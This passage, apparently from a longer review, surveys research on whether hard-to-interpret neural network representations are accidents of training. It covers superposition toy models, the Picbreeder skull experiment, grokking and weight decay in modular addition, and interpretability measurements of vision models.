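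With 256 to 512 neurons, the cleaner networks, which started with negative biases, had slightly higher losses than the others. They had slightly lower losses once the neurons outnumbered the 512 features. This agrees with the theory that sharing neurons is useful when they are scarce. It also means that mixing did not lower the loss of the networks with 1,024 neurons.

Training most clearly missed a better solution on a harder task, in which the network had to output the absolute value of each feature. The more monosemantic networks had visibly lower losses, but training often produced more polysemantic ones. To get monosemantic networks, Jermyn and colleagues needed a higher learning rate or slower weight decay on the biases, in addition to negative starting biases. Faster decay made networks harder to interpret, and the researchers suspect this is because the task takes longer to learn,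 so the decay removes the negative biases before monosemantic neurons have formed.

They also compared their method with an L1 penalty on activations, which made networks more monosemantic too. In the work of Lecomte and colleagues, the same kind of penalty leads to shared neurons. These results are compatible because the penalty only favors using few neurons for each feature. It does not stop two features from using the same neuron, so its effect depends on whether sharing increases the loss.

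Braun (2025) shows that in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions, many sets of weights reach the lowest possible error with different internal representations. These solutions differ in their sensitivity to noise, so training with added noise could favour some of them even though the error alone does not.

### Arrangements that training leaves behind

Some suboptimal codes last for only part of training. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tracks the reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues as it learns to store six features in two dimensions, with one feature active in each input. A clean code is impossible with fewer dimensions than features, so the experiment shows whether training can move from one overlapping arrangement to a better one.

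In two dimensions, one can draw the feature directions as arrows on a page. Chen and colleagues proved that arrangements of four, five or six equally spaced arrows are critical points. The loss has no slope at a critical point, so training slows down nearby even if a better solution exists.

With four arrows at right angles, the network recovers four features exactly and leaves out two. Each missing feature adds 1/18 to the loss, for a total of 0.111. Five arrows interfere slightly but leave out only one feature, and the loss falls to 0.0687. If the network also outputs the missing feature's average value, 1/12, the loss falls by (1/12)² to 0.0618. With six arrows, the loss is 0.0482.

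They started one set of runs near a four-arrow arrangement, with a little random noise, and trained on 1,000 examples for 4,500 passes. The loss stayed level for long periods, then dropped suddenly as the arrows rearranged. Some runs went from four arrows to five and then learned to output the average for the missing feature. Others improved their biases but kept four arrows.

Chen and colleagues saw no run go from five arrows to six, although this would lower the loss by 22 percent. They also sampled networks from the Bayesian posterior, which gives more weight to networks that fit the data well. In these samples, six arrows replaced five as the most common arrangement once there were 600 to 700 examples. So the data favoured the better arrangement, but training did not reach it. They note that the change may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

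These networks did not become easier to interpret when they left a poor arrangement. Four arrows at right angles form two opposite pairs, which a rotation can place on separate axes, but no rotation separates five arrows as neatly. Training moved towards lower loss and greater complexity. Chen and colleagues measured complexity with a quantity that, in the simplest cases, is half the number of independent weight changes that affect the loss.

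### The skull experiment

Shared neurons are only one way a representation can be hard to read. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations (FER), which split single concepts and mix unrelated ones. They compare this to a program full of copied code, where every change has side effects. The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), which captures each regularity once and keeps independent factors separate.

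Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting any hidden neuron's activation across all the pixels also produces an image, which shows everything that neuron does.

The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made the next generation by changing their networks' weights and occasionally adding neurons and connections. Other visitors could continue from any published image. Nobody set a target, and one line of descent eventually led to a picture of a skull.

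Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network to draw the same skull with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. At first they used the evolved network's irregular wiring with new random weights, but all three attempts got stuck in local minima. They therefore converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that performed the same computation. They then trained this layered architecture from random weights for 100,000 steps on all the pixels of a 256 × 256 image. The resulting skull looked identical to the original.

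In the evolved network's neuron images, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons represented the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network had only 24 distinct images because many of its neurons just passed an earlier result forward. The SGD network had many more, most of them irregular patchworks of fine detail, and the two halves of the skull did not become symmetric until the output layer.

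Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, another made the skull wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the SGD network, changing a weight distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The researchers say the published examples show both networks at their best, but they released the full set.

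A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. The evolved apple network represented the background, the fruit and the stem separately, and changing a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the network trained with SGD, weights that changed the size of the apple also changed the stem.

In this experiment the clean solution exists, because the layered architecture can hold the evolved network's weights and reproduces the target exactly with them. So neither a lack of neurons nor the loss forced the SGD network into its disorganised representation.

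### Objections to the skull experiment

The SGD network might have an orderly code that does not line up with its neurons. Kumar and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis, which rotates the axes of each layer to follow the directions of greatest variation. The images became slightly more organised but remained far less so than the evolved network's. The researchers also changed the weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The evolved network's skull still changed in orderly ways, while the SGD network's skull still lost its structure. These results make a simple rotation an unlikely explanation. The SGD network could still have a few meaningful directions that neither method would find, and the researchers acknowledge that principal component analysis is only one of many possible rotations.

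The networks also use an unusual mix of functions, including sines and bell curves, which make repetition and symmetry easy to express, but the disorder does not depend on these functions. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with ReLU networks, many of the neuron images this time showed skull shapes, but with erratic fine patterns on top that cancelled out only at the end.

A more serious problem is how small the task is. Each network is trained on every pixel of one picture, so a general rule such as symmetry would help it little. Kumar and colleagues reply that the picture represents a network's entire behaviour, because it covers all possible inputs. That answers the complaint that they studied only one output, but it doesn't show what happens with more varied data. They suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then many more, but have not done so. They accept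 that this might produce a unified code or just more fracture with a lower loss.

The comparison is also uneven because human choice shaped the evolved networks. Visitors to Picbreeder looked at slightly altered copies of a network and kept the ones they liked. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes this favourably, saying that Picbreeder selects for networks whose changes produce variety that people find compelling. The weight sweeps measure almost the same property, so it is unsurprising that the evolved networks did well on them. SGD training had no comparable pressure towards this property.

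Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT without human selection, using Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that aiming directly at a target matters more than the difference between evolution and SGD, though a larger network is not necessarily fractured. The order of discovery may also matter. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before the skull, and a face-like structure also came first, so later changes could build on both. SGD, by contrast, optimized directly for the finished picture.

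The experiment is good evidence that two networks can behave identically and be organised very differently, but weaker evidence about why their organisation differs. Later work has taken up the comparison. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), for example, reviews the butterfly networks as background.

There is less evidence that FER occurs in language models. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have learned one general method of addition, or separate methods that cover more cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of FER. The toy models give reason to doubt that this is true in general, since their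 features overlap even in the encoding with the lowest loss.

### Which accidents last

Training can easily move a network out of a poor arrangement when small changes steadily lower the loss. This is why networks in Chen and colleagues' experiments could go from four arrows to five, after a delay. Readability can also improve when the loss hardly moves. When Jermyn and colleagues made some features much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had levelled off, so stopping at that point would have been too early. They attribute the rise to rare features, which take a long time to learn and contribute little to the loss.

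Jermyn and colleagues trained mixed networks at low learning rates, and these did not turn into clean ones even when training continued well past the point where the loss levelled off. They take this as weak evidence that no path of equal loss connects the two kinds of solution. The neurons shared by chance in the L1 experiment should also last, because the penalty keeps the network from separating the features. Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy and resuming training, in the hope that each copy would take over one of the features. They do not report testing this.

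The skull is harder to classify. Its disorder survived 100,000 steps, but the published training settings list no weight decay. Once the picture was nearly perfect, the remaining error provided almost no training signal to reorganise the network. Kumar and colleagues expect that unifying the two halves at that stage would take substantial resources, if it is possible at all, and leave open whether a late clean-up like the one in grokking could do it.

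## Grokking and weight decay: what long training does to small networks

Some small networks do go through the kind of late clean-up that might have repaired the skull network. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on several algorithmic tasks and reported that test accuracy often rose sharply long after training accuracy had reached 100 percent. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Anyone judging these networks by their training loss would have stopped much earlier and concluded that they had only memorised their examples.

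The best-understood case is a network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on the rest.

### Addition on a circle

The finished network treats the numbers as marks around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), does the same for *b*, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

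cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The result is the position of the sum on the circle. The network needs no separate step for sums above 112, because going past the last mark leads back to the start. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

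With only one frequency, the correct answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. For *k* = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by editing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. They also found that the output layer uses just ten directions from the network's 512 neurons, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Erasing those ten directions made the network worse than guessing at random.

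The code is readable, but it does not have one neuron per concept. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a single frequency, and 44 of those share frequency 14. The network also does not need superposition, since it has hundreds of neurons to represent ten directions. Grokking here replaced a messy memorised solution with an orderly code in a network with plenty of room, so it is not evidence that long training removes overlap a network needs.

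The frequencies differ from one random start to another, but the method of addition stays the same, as one would expect if only the clutter is transient. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the frequencies emerge through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some have a head start in the random initial weights.

### Gradual change beneath a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. Their restricted loss is the error after keeping only the five key frequencies in the output, so it shows how well the general method would do alone. Their excluded loss is the error on the training examples after removing those frequencies, so it shows how well the network could do by memorisation.

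| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The general circuit grows for about 8,000 epochs while the ordinary training and test losses hardly move. During that time the network relies progressively less on memorisation, even for the examples it has memorised. Test accuracy jumps only in the clean-up phase. The sum of the squared weights falls throughout circuit formation and falls faster during clean-up, when the weights also concentrate sharply on a few frequencies.

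These measures require knowing the answer in advance, so nobody could have used them to predict the jump. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) used measures that do not depend on the task. They studied a network's last layer separately from the layers before it, on modular addition and two other artificial tasks. The representations that reached the last layer improved slowly and steadily from early on, while the last layer fitted the training examples much faster. They also re-examined a reported case of grokking on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and attributed the delay to an unusual training set-up that first made the representations worse.

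Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly activations vary across directions, on a scale from 0 (all the variation lies along one direction) to 1 (it is spread equally). In all ten main runs, the value fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier. When they kept the activations spread out while the size of the weights followed its usual course, the networks generalised about 8,300 steps later on average. Networks without attention layers never generalised even though their activations concentrated, so a more compact representation does not always generalise better.

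### Why weight decay favours the general solution

When two solutions fit the training data equally well, weight decay gives the one with smaller weights a lower total loss. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows the effect in a model with two weights, which computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2.

Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. If we write them as 1 + *s* and 1 − *s*, their squares add up to 2 + 2*s*², and the model's output for 3 + 4 is 7 − *s*. With *s* = 1, the weights are 2 and 0, the sum of squares is 4, and the model outputs 6. With *s* = 0, both weights are 1, the sum of squares is 2, and the model adds any two numbers correctly. Training fits the example within about ten steps, and weight decay then takes a few hundred steps to move the weights towards 1 and 1.

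The example also shows that decay favors small weights, whether or not they encode the correct rule. If the correct rule had been "double the first number", the same training example would fit it, but decay would have moved the model away from the right answer. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) proves that with very weak decay, a model first fits the data and then drifts towards smaller weights while still fitting it. The paper notes that this result alone does not imply better performance on new data.

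*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* uses the number of training examples to explain why general solutions should have smaller weights. A network that already answers correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows because it has to store every additional example, whereas a general circuit handles additional examples without any change.

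The researchers checked this by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data that nearly all of the output came from the general method. To reach the same confidence, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, but the general networks did not. Individual networks varied a good deal, and a few memorising ones were more efficient than the general ones.

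For a delay to occur, the general circuit must take longer to learn as well as be more efficient. In a simulation where both circuits developed at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss.

The theory implies a critical dataset size, below which memorising needs smaller weights than generalising. To test this, the researchers kept training networks that had already grokked, but on only a small part of the data. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100 percent to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay did not affect this threshold. They also trained 200 new networks with slightly more data than the estimated critical size. At least six of these settled at middling test accuracy, apparently with both the memorising and generalising circuits active, and others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

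Memorisation is therefore temporary only if there is enough data. Below the critical dataset size, the memorising representation has a lower total loss than the interpretable one, so it is optimal, and further training will replace the interpretable representation with it.

### A sweep of weight-decay settings

In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to do addition and multiplication modulo 97 at once. A second group also learned to add two squares. Xu trained three networks at each setting and recorded when test accuracy first reached 90 percent.

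| Weight decay | Two tasks: average steps until addition generalised | Decay × steps | Three tasks: steps until all had generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 | 13,300 | 13,900 to 30,500 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 8,100 | 25,000 to 27,000 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 8,500 | 47,800 to 62,400 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 9,000 | 69,400 to 90,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 9,800 | 149,300 to 232,400 |
| 0 | never | – | never |

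"Never" here means not within the 50,000 to 250,000 steps that Xu allowed. For settings from 0.1 to 0.5, the time to generalise is close to inversely proportional to the decay. At each step, decay shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the setting in the table times the learning rate of 0.001. A weight subject only to decay would have shrunk by a factor of several thousand by the time these networks generalised.

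The networks did not always generalise on all their tasks at the same time. One three-task network generalised on multiplication at step 17,900, on the sum of squares at step 24,800 and on addition at step 30,500. For thousands of steps, it had a general solution to one task and a memorised solution to another.

Xu then tried to compress the finished two-task networks by simplifying the change that training had made to their weights. Each weight matrix has 128 independent components. Keeping only the 64 largest components of the change reduced accuracy to about 1 percent, or chance level. Keeping only the largest half of the individual weight changes had the same effect, although these made up 99.3 percent of the total by squared size. Even making the whole change 5 percent larger or smaller destroyed the solution. Xu concludes that the general solution is spread across the full rank of the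 weights and that no small part of it can be extracted.

These tests may exaggerate how spread out the solution is, because they compress the difference between the final and initial weights. Weight decay has removed almost all trace of the initial weights by the end of training, so the difference contains the initial random matrix with its sign reversed. A random matrix has full rank whatever the network has learned, and compressing the difference puts part of that matrix back into the network. In the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, ten directions reproduce the map from neurons to outputs with an error below 0.55 percent of its size. Truong and colleagues also cite DeMoss and colleagues, who compressed networks by a factor of 30 to 40 after training them with a penalty that favours simple weight matrices.

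A network that generalises can still be hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues could infer from high test accuracy that their network had learned a general method, but they still had to discover that it used waves. Deleting the smaller weights might have broken the network without revealing how it worked. Failing to compress a network also doesn't prove that it is uninterpretable, because an orderly algorithm can be spread over hundreds of neurons.

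### Grokking without weight decay

If shrinking weights cause grokking, networks should generalise when their weights become small enough. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width, with different designs and settings, generalised at similar average weight sizes of about 0.022, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The activation function changed how quickly weight decay brought the weights down to this level, but not the level.

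*Deep Grokking* (2024) reports a case in which weight size did not predict generalisation. Two networks of the same depth, trained on datasets of different sizes, generalised differently although their weights shrank in nearly the same way. The two findings are compatible if small weights help only when there is enough data, as the efficiency theory would predict.

The cause could also run the other way, with a general solution allowing the weights to shrink. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) separates these possibilities by repeatedly rescaling the weights to a fixed size. Networks still generalised quickly if each training step was large relative to the weights. Raising the learning rate could also trigger grokking at a chosen moment. On this account, weight decay helps partly because it shrinks the weights, so a step of the same size changes them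 proportionally more. However, large relative steps were not sufficient in networks with layer normalisation, a common operation that rescales activations.

Others have seen grokking without the regularisation that Nanda and colleagues needed. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022) links it to repeated cycles of instability in training, which may act as a hidden form of regularisation. With strong enough weight decay, both the cycles and the delay before generalisation disappeared. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* acknowledges that grokking without weight decay is the biggest limitation of its theory. It proposes that gradient descent itself has a weaker bias towards efficient circuits, which would explain why reducing weight decay slows grokking but doesn't always prevent it.

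In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) go further and say that their experiments refute the link with weight decay. They first trained a network to add modulo 113 until it grokked. They then trained a second network to add modulo 107 from a small set of examples while also imitating the first network's output probabilities. The second network generalised without weight decay, even with 20 percent of the possible pairs, and its weights kept growing.

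This shows that a network can reach a general solution without shrinking its weights. It is weaker evidence about ordinary grokking, because the training used information from the first network, which already had the general method. Without that information, networks trained with no weight decay did not generalise within 15,000 iterations.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network that grokked without weight decay. Its weights kept growing, and much later it lost the ability to generalise again. The same network trained with a small amount of decay settled on a stable solution. So even if longer training makes a network tidier, the improvement may not last unless something such as weight decay stabilises it.

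Two theories from 2026 help explain these results. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model with one weak feature that always predicts the right answer and many noise features unrelated to the answer. The model quickly uses the noise to fit its training examples. If there are fewer noise features than examples, however, the noise cannot fit them all, and the remaining error slowly strengthens the useful feature until the model no longer relies on the noise. Grokking then happens without weight decay, and it is delayed because the useful feature is weak.

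*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) covers training with weight decay, which prevents a network from fitting its examples exactly. The small error that remains keeps changing the network's features. The theory predicts a delay inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, as in most of Xu's sweep, and the team confirmed this pattern on a grid of 84 by 90 settings. They also note that simple linear models, which learn no new features, can have the same delay, so the delay alone is not enough to tell what is changing inside a network.

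In both theories, leftover training error drives the late learning. This error can come from weight decay or from a network's inability to fit all its examples by memorisation.

### More training or more data

In modular addition, more training on the same examples eventually produced a readable code. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where it made the code less readable. They used the reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues with 10,000 features, each active in one in a thousand examples, and usually two hidden dimensions. They trained each network on a fixed set of examples instead of continually drawing new ones.

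When the network was trained on few examples, the directions of its features looked disordered, but the examples themselves formed a regular polygon when plotted in the hidden layer. The network had given each example its own direction and stored the examples in superposition. With many examples, five features formed a regular pentagon and the network largely ignored the other features. A network whose general features look disorderly may therefore represent the examples it has memorised in a simple structure.

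Between these two regimes, the test loss rose before falling again, a pattern known as double descent. In networks with four hidden dimensions, longer training made this rise larger. Very strong weight decay removed it. At 10,000 examples, some networks briefly learned general features but lost them by the end of training, the reverse of grokking.

In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn examined what determines when general features appear. In networks with two hidden dimensions, they appeared once each feature had occurred about ten times in the data, and changing the weight decay did not change this threshold. The critical dataset size in modular addition did not depend on the strength of weight decay either.

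In a later note, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan report preliminary results from training the same model at many learning rates. Memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. As the dataset grew, the best solution stored groups of similar examples instead of individual ones. The confusing structures they had seen with intermediate amounts of data were failures of optimisation, which they expect to be less common in more realistic models with more dimensions.

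The original networks had learned general features from about 10,000 examples onwards. So between 10,000 and 500,000 examples, the general code did not have the lowest training loss. These networks were easy to interpret because training had missed the optimum, which complicates the view that unreadable codes are accidents of training.

Longer training probably has opposite effects in these experiments because the general solutions differ in how well they fit the training data. The general method for modular addition answers every training example correctly, so a network can adopt it without losing accuracy. In the reconstruction task, a general code always leaves some error because two dimensions cannot hold 10,000 features, so a network can reduce its training loss further by memorising. More data helps in both cases because it makes memorising harder.

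### Two effects of weight decay

Weight decay removes memorised detail in grokking and improves test performance, but in the reconstruction networks of Liu and colleagues it removed the rarer features and made performance worse. Both effects occur because weight decay penalises every weight, so a network keeps only what lowers its training loss by more than the penalty on the weights involved.

Memorising a training example lowers the loss on that example alone, learning a rare feature lowers it on the few inputs where the feature occurs, and learning a general method lowers it on all of them. In an online discussion of *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, one of its authors points out that a single example is the sparsest feature possible. A real but very rare feature has much the same effect on the training loss as a memorised example, and weight decay affects both alike.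 They differ only on new data, where the rare feature will occur again and the exact training example usually will not.

The model of Gning and Dohmatob shows that decay can even remove the one feature that generalises. A weaker feature needs larger weights to have the same effect on the output, so it costs more. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, the useful feature's final contribution to the output is about

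1 − λ/(0.1ε), or zero if this is negative,

where λ is the decay and ε is the strength of the feature. A contribution of 1 would be ideal. If ε is 0.01, a decay of 0.0001 leaves a contribution of 0.9, but a decay of 0.001 removes the feature entirely. A feature ten times as strong would still contribute 0.9 at that higher setting.

This suggests that as decay increases, a network will tend to lose memorised examples first, then rare or weak features, and finally the ability to fit its data at all. Pracher and colleagues observed the later stages. Their networks failed to generalise above a certain level of decay, and at still higher levels they could not fit the training examples. Networks may well become easier to interpret as decay increases, but beyond some point this is because they represent less.

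### What carries over to large models

Developers usually train large language models for only one or a few passes over their data. Memorising a passage is of little use if it never appears again in training, so good training performance depends mostly on what generalises. Nanda and colleagues found that even in modular addition, training and test loss fall together without the delay when the network has enough data. A large model trained this way has no long period of perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, so there is no obvious stage for a clean-up like the one in modular addition.

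The sudden jump is also unlikely to carry over to language models. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* argues that it requires two distinct groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, with nothing in between. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, probably through many circuits that vary in learning speed and efficiency. Some of them could still improve late in training while the overall loss changes smoothly. Truong and colleagues cite one report of grokking-like changes that happen at different times during language-model training.

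Most of the theories also describe what happens after a network has fitted its training data almost perfectly. A language model never reaches that point, because the next word in a text isn't always predictable. Weight decay still affects what the model learns, but throughout training it competes with the pressure to reduce a large remaining error.

Repeated data is the most direct parallel. In Jermyn's experiments with the reconstruction model, including five copies of one example among 30,000 was enough to make the network give that example its own direction, replacing one of the five general features. A text that appears many times in a language model's training data could have a similar effect, even in a single pass over the data. Olah found a possible sign of memorisation in a small network trained on MNIST. By one measure, a few digits took up almost 100 times as much of the representation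 as usual, and these digits tended to look strange.

Some evidence suggests that weight decay also affects which of two working methods a transformer keeps. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* cites experiments on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the input. This ability later gave way to recall from the weights in networks trained without weight decay, but remained strong in those trained with it. The paper suggests that the in-context method survives because it is general and therefore more efficient, but does not test this explanation.

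## Vision models: interpretability over training and across models

Nanda and colleagues worked out the whole algorithm that a network learned for modular addition. Networks that classify photographs are too large for this, so researchers instead estimate how many of a network's units people can interpret, and compare that number between checkpoints or between networks. In a convolutional network, the most common type in this work, a unit is usually one channel of a layer. It applies the same filter at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations instead of a single number.

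### Counting units that match a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared units with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, textures and colours, using images labelled to show where each concept appears. For each unit, they found the image areas where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They divided the overlap between these areas and a concept's labelled areas by the total area that either covered. If the ratio was above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector of that concept. They measured a layer's interpretability by the number of different concepts its units detected.

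This method misses any concept not on the list. It also provides little evidence about polysemanticity, because Bau and colleagues recorded only the best match for each unit. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars could still count as a cat detector.

They used the method to test whether individual units have any special status. They took the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and applied a random rotation to its 256 units. The number of concepts detected fell by 80 percent. Since a rotation loses no information, the readable code and the unreadable one can perform equally well, and in this case training had found the readable one. (The network could not have learned the rotated code without an extra step, since its units cannot have negative activations.)

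Batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales activations during training, also made the units much harder to match with concepts. Accuracy hardly changed, at 50.5 percent with it and 50.0 percent without it. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate the axes of its representations as it learns. If so, these units became less readable without the network having to store more features.

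Three networks trained from new random initializations had similar numbers of detectors. We would expect this if the code were optimal, but it doesn't rule out accidents, because the number of chance collisions in a layer of 256 units would also be fairly stable.

Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. At 256 images per step, that is just over one pass through the 2.4 million training images. Bau and colleagues found no sign that units first detected textures or materials and later switched to objects.

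In a slightly modified network, tripling the last convolutional layer to 768 units clearly increased the number of concepts detected, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new ones. The network may have run out of concepts that help with its task, or it may have been unable to separate more of them.

Bau and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors tended to be more accurate on a new task, recognising human actions. Later studies found no such benefit. This may be partly because Bau and colleagues counted concepts per layer, which gives layers with more units more chances to match a concept, whereas the later studies averaged over units.

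### A prediction test for people

Borowski and colleagues designed a test that doesn't require a list of concepts. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it weakly. The participant sees two new images, one of each kind, and has to pick the one that activates the unit more, so guessing is correct 50 percent of the time.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this test to compare nine networks, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks.

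There were reasons to expect larger networks or more training data to make vision models easier to interpret. Larger networks have more units, so they might need to share fewer of them between features. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, which could mean that they rely on more familiar features.

The study found that neither larger models nor larger datasets improved interpretability. Participants were right about 80 percent of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT) were harder. Widening ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, did not help either. The networks' accuracy at classifying images varied much more, from about 60 to 85 percent.

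The 80 percent figure also comes from the easiest version of the test, in which the two new images are among the most extreme for that unit. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme images, starting with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and performance dropped sharply. People can often recognise what activates a unit most strongly without being able to predict how it responds to more ordinary images.

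### Replacing the participants

Testing every unit of a network this way would be very expensive, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images would look to a person.

Let *q*⁺ be the new image that activates the unit strongly and *q*⁻ the one that activates it weakly. *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ are the two sets of example images, and *s*(*q*, *E*) is the average similarity between an image and a set. The method calculates

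*D* = [*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)] − [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)]

and converts it into a probability of choosing correctly, 1/(1 + e^(−α*D*)). If neither new image resembles one set more than the other, *D* is zero and the probability is one half. The machine interpretability score is the average probability over 20 such tasks for the same unit. The only constant they fitted was α, using 5 percent of the units for which they had human results.

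The score's correlation with people's performance is 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. For individual units, random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, then ran the test with 236 new participants. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

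They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. The correlation was about −0.5, so differences in accuracy account for roughly a quarter of the variation in the score. The networks also differ in design and training data, so the correlation does not show that higher accuracy itself makes units less interpretable.

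The best units score about 0.95 in nearly every network. Most of the difference between networks comes from the worst units, and some networks have a distinct group that scores only slightly above chance. If the units in this group are heavily polysemantic, superposition could explain much of the difference.

Layers that are wide relative to the rest of their network also tend to score higher, as one would expect if they have less need to share units. The results for depth are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Scores rise through most of a network's depth, whereas Elhage and colleagues report that the proportion of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 increases with depth. Both could be true if the images that activate a late unit most strongly mostly show one kind of object, which makes them easy to recognise even when the unit also responds to other things.

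### One epoch up, 99 epochs down

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for 100 epochs to see how the score changed. The average score was already above chance before training, when many units responded to colour. It rose to about 0.93 during the first epoch, mainly because of the later layers, and then declined over the remaining 99 as accuracy improved.

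Further training made the units less readable, which is the opposite of what the transient answer predicts. However, this was a single ResNet-50 run, and the network was still learning its task. In modular addition, the clean-up came only long after the network had fitted its training examples. The ResNet-50 run doesn't show what would happen if training continued long after accuracy stopped improving.

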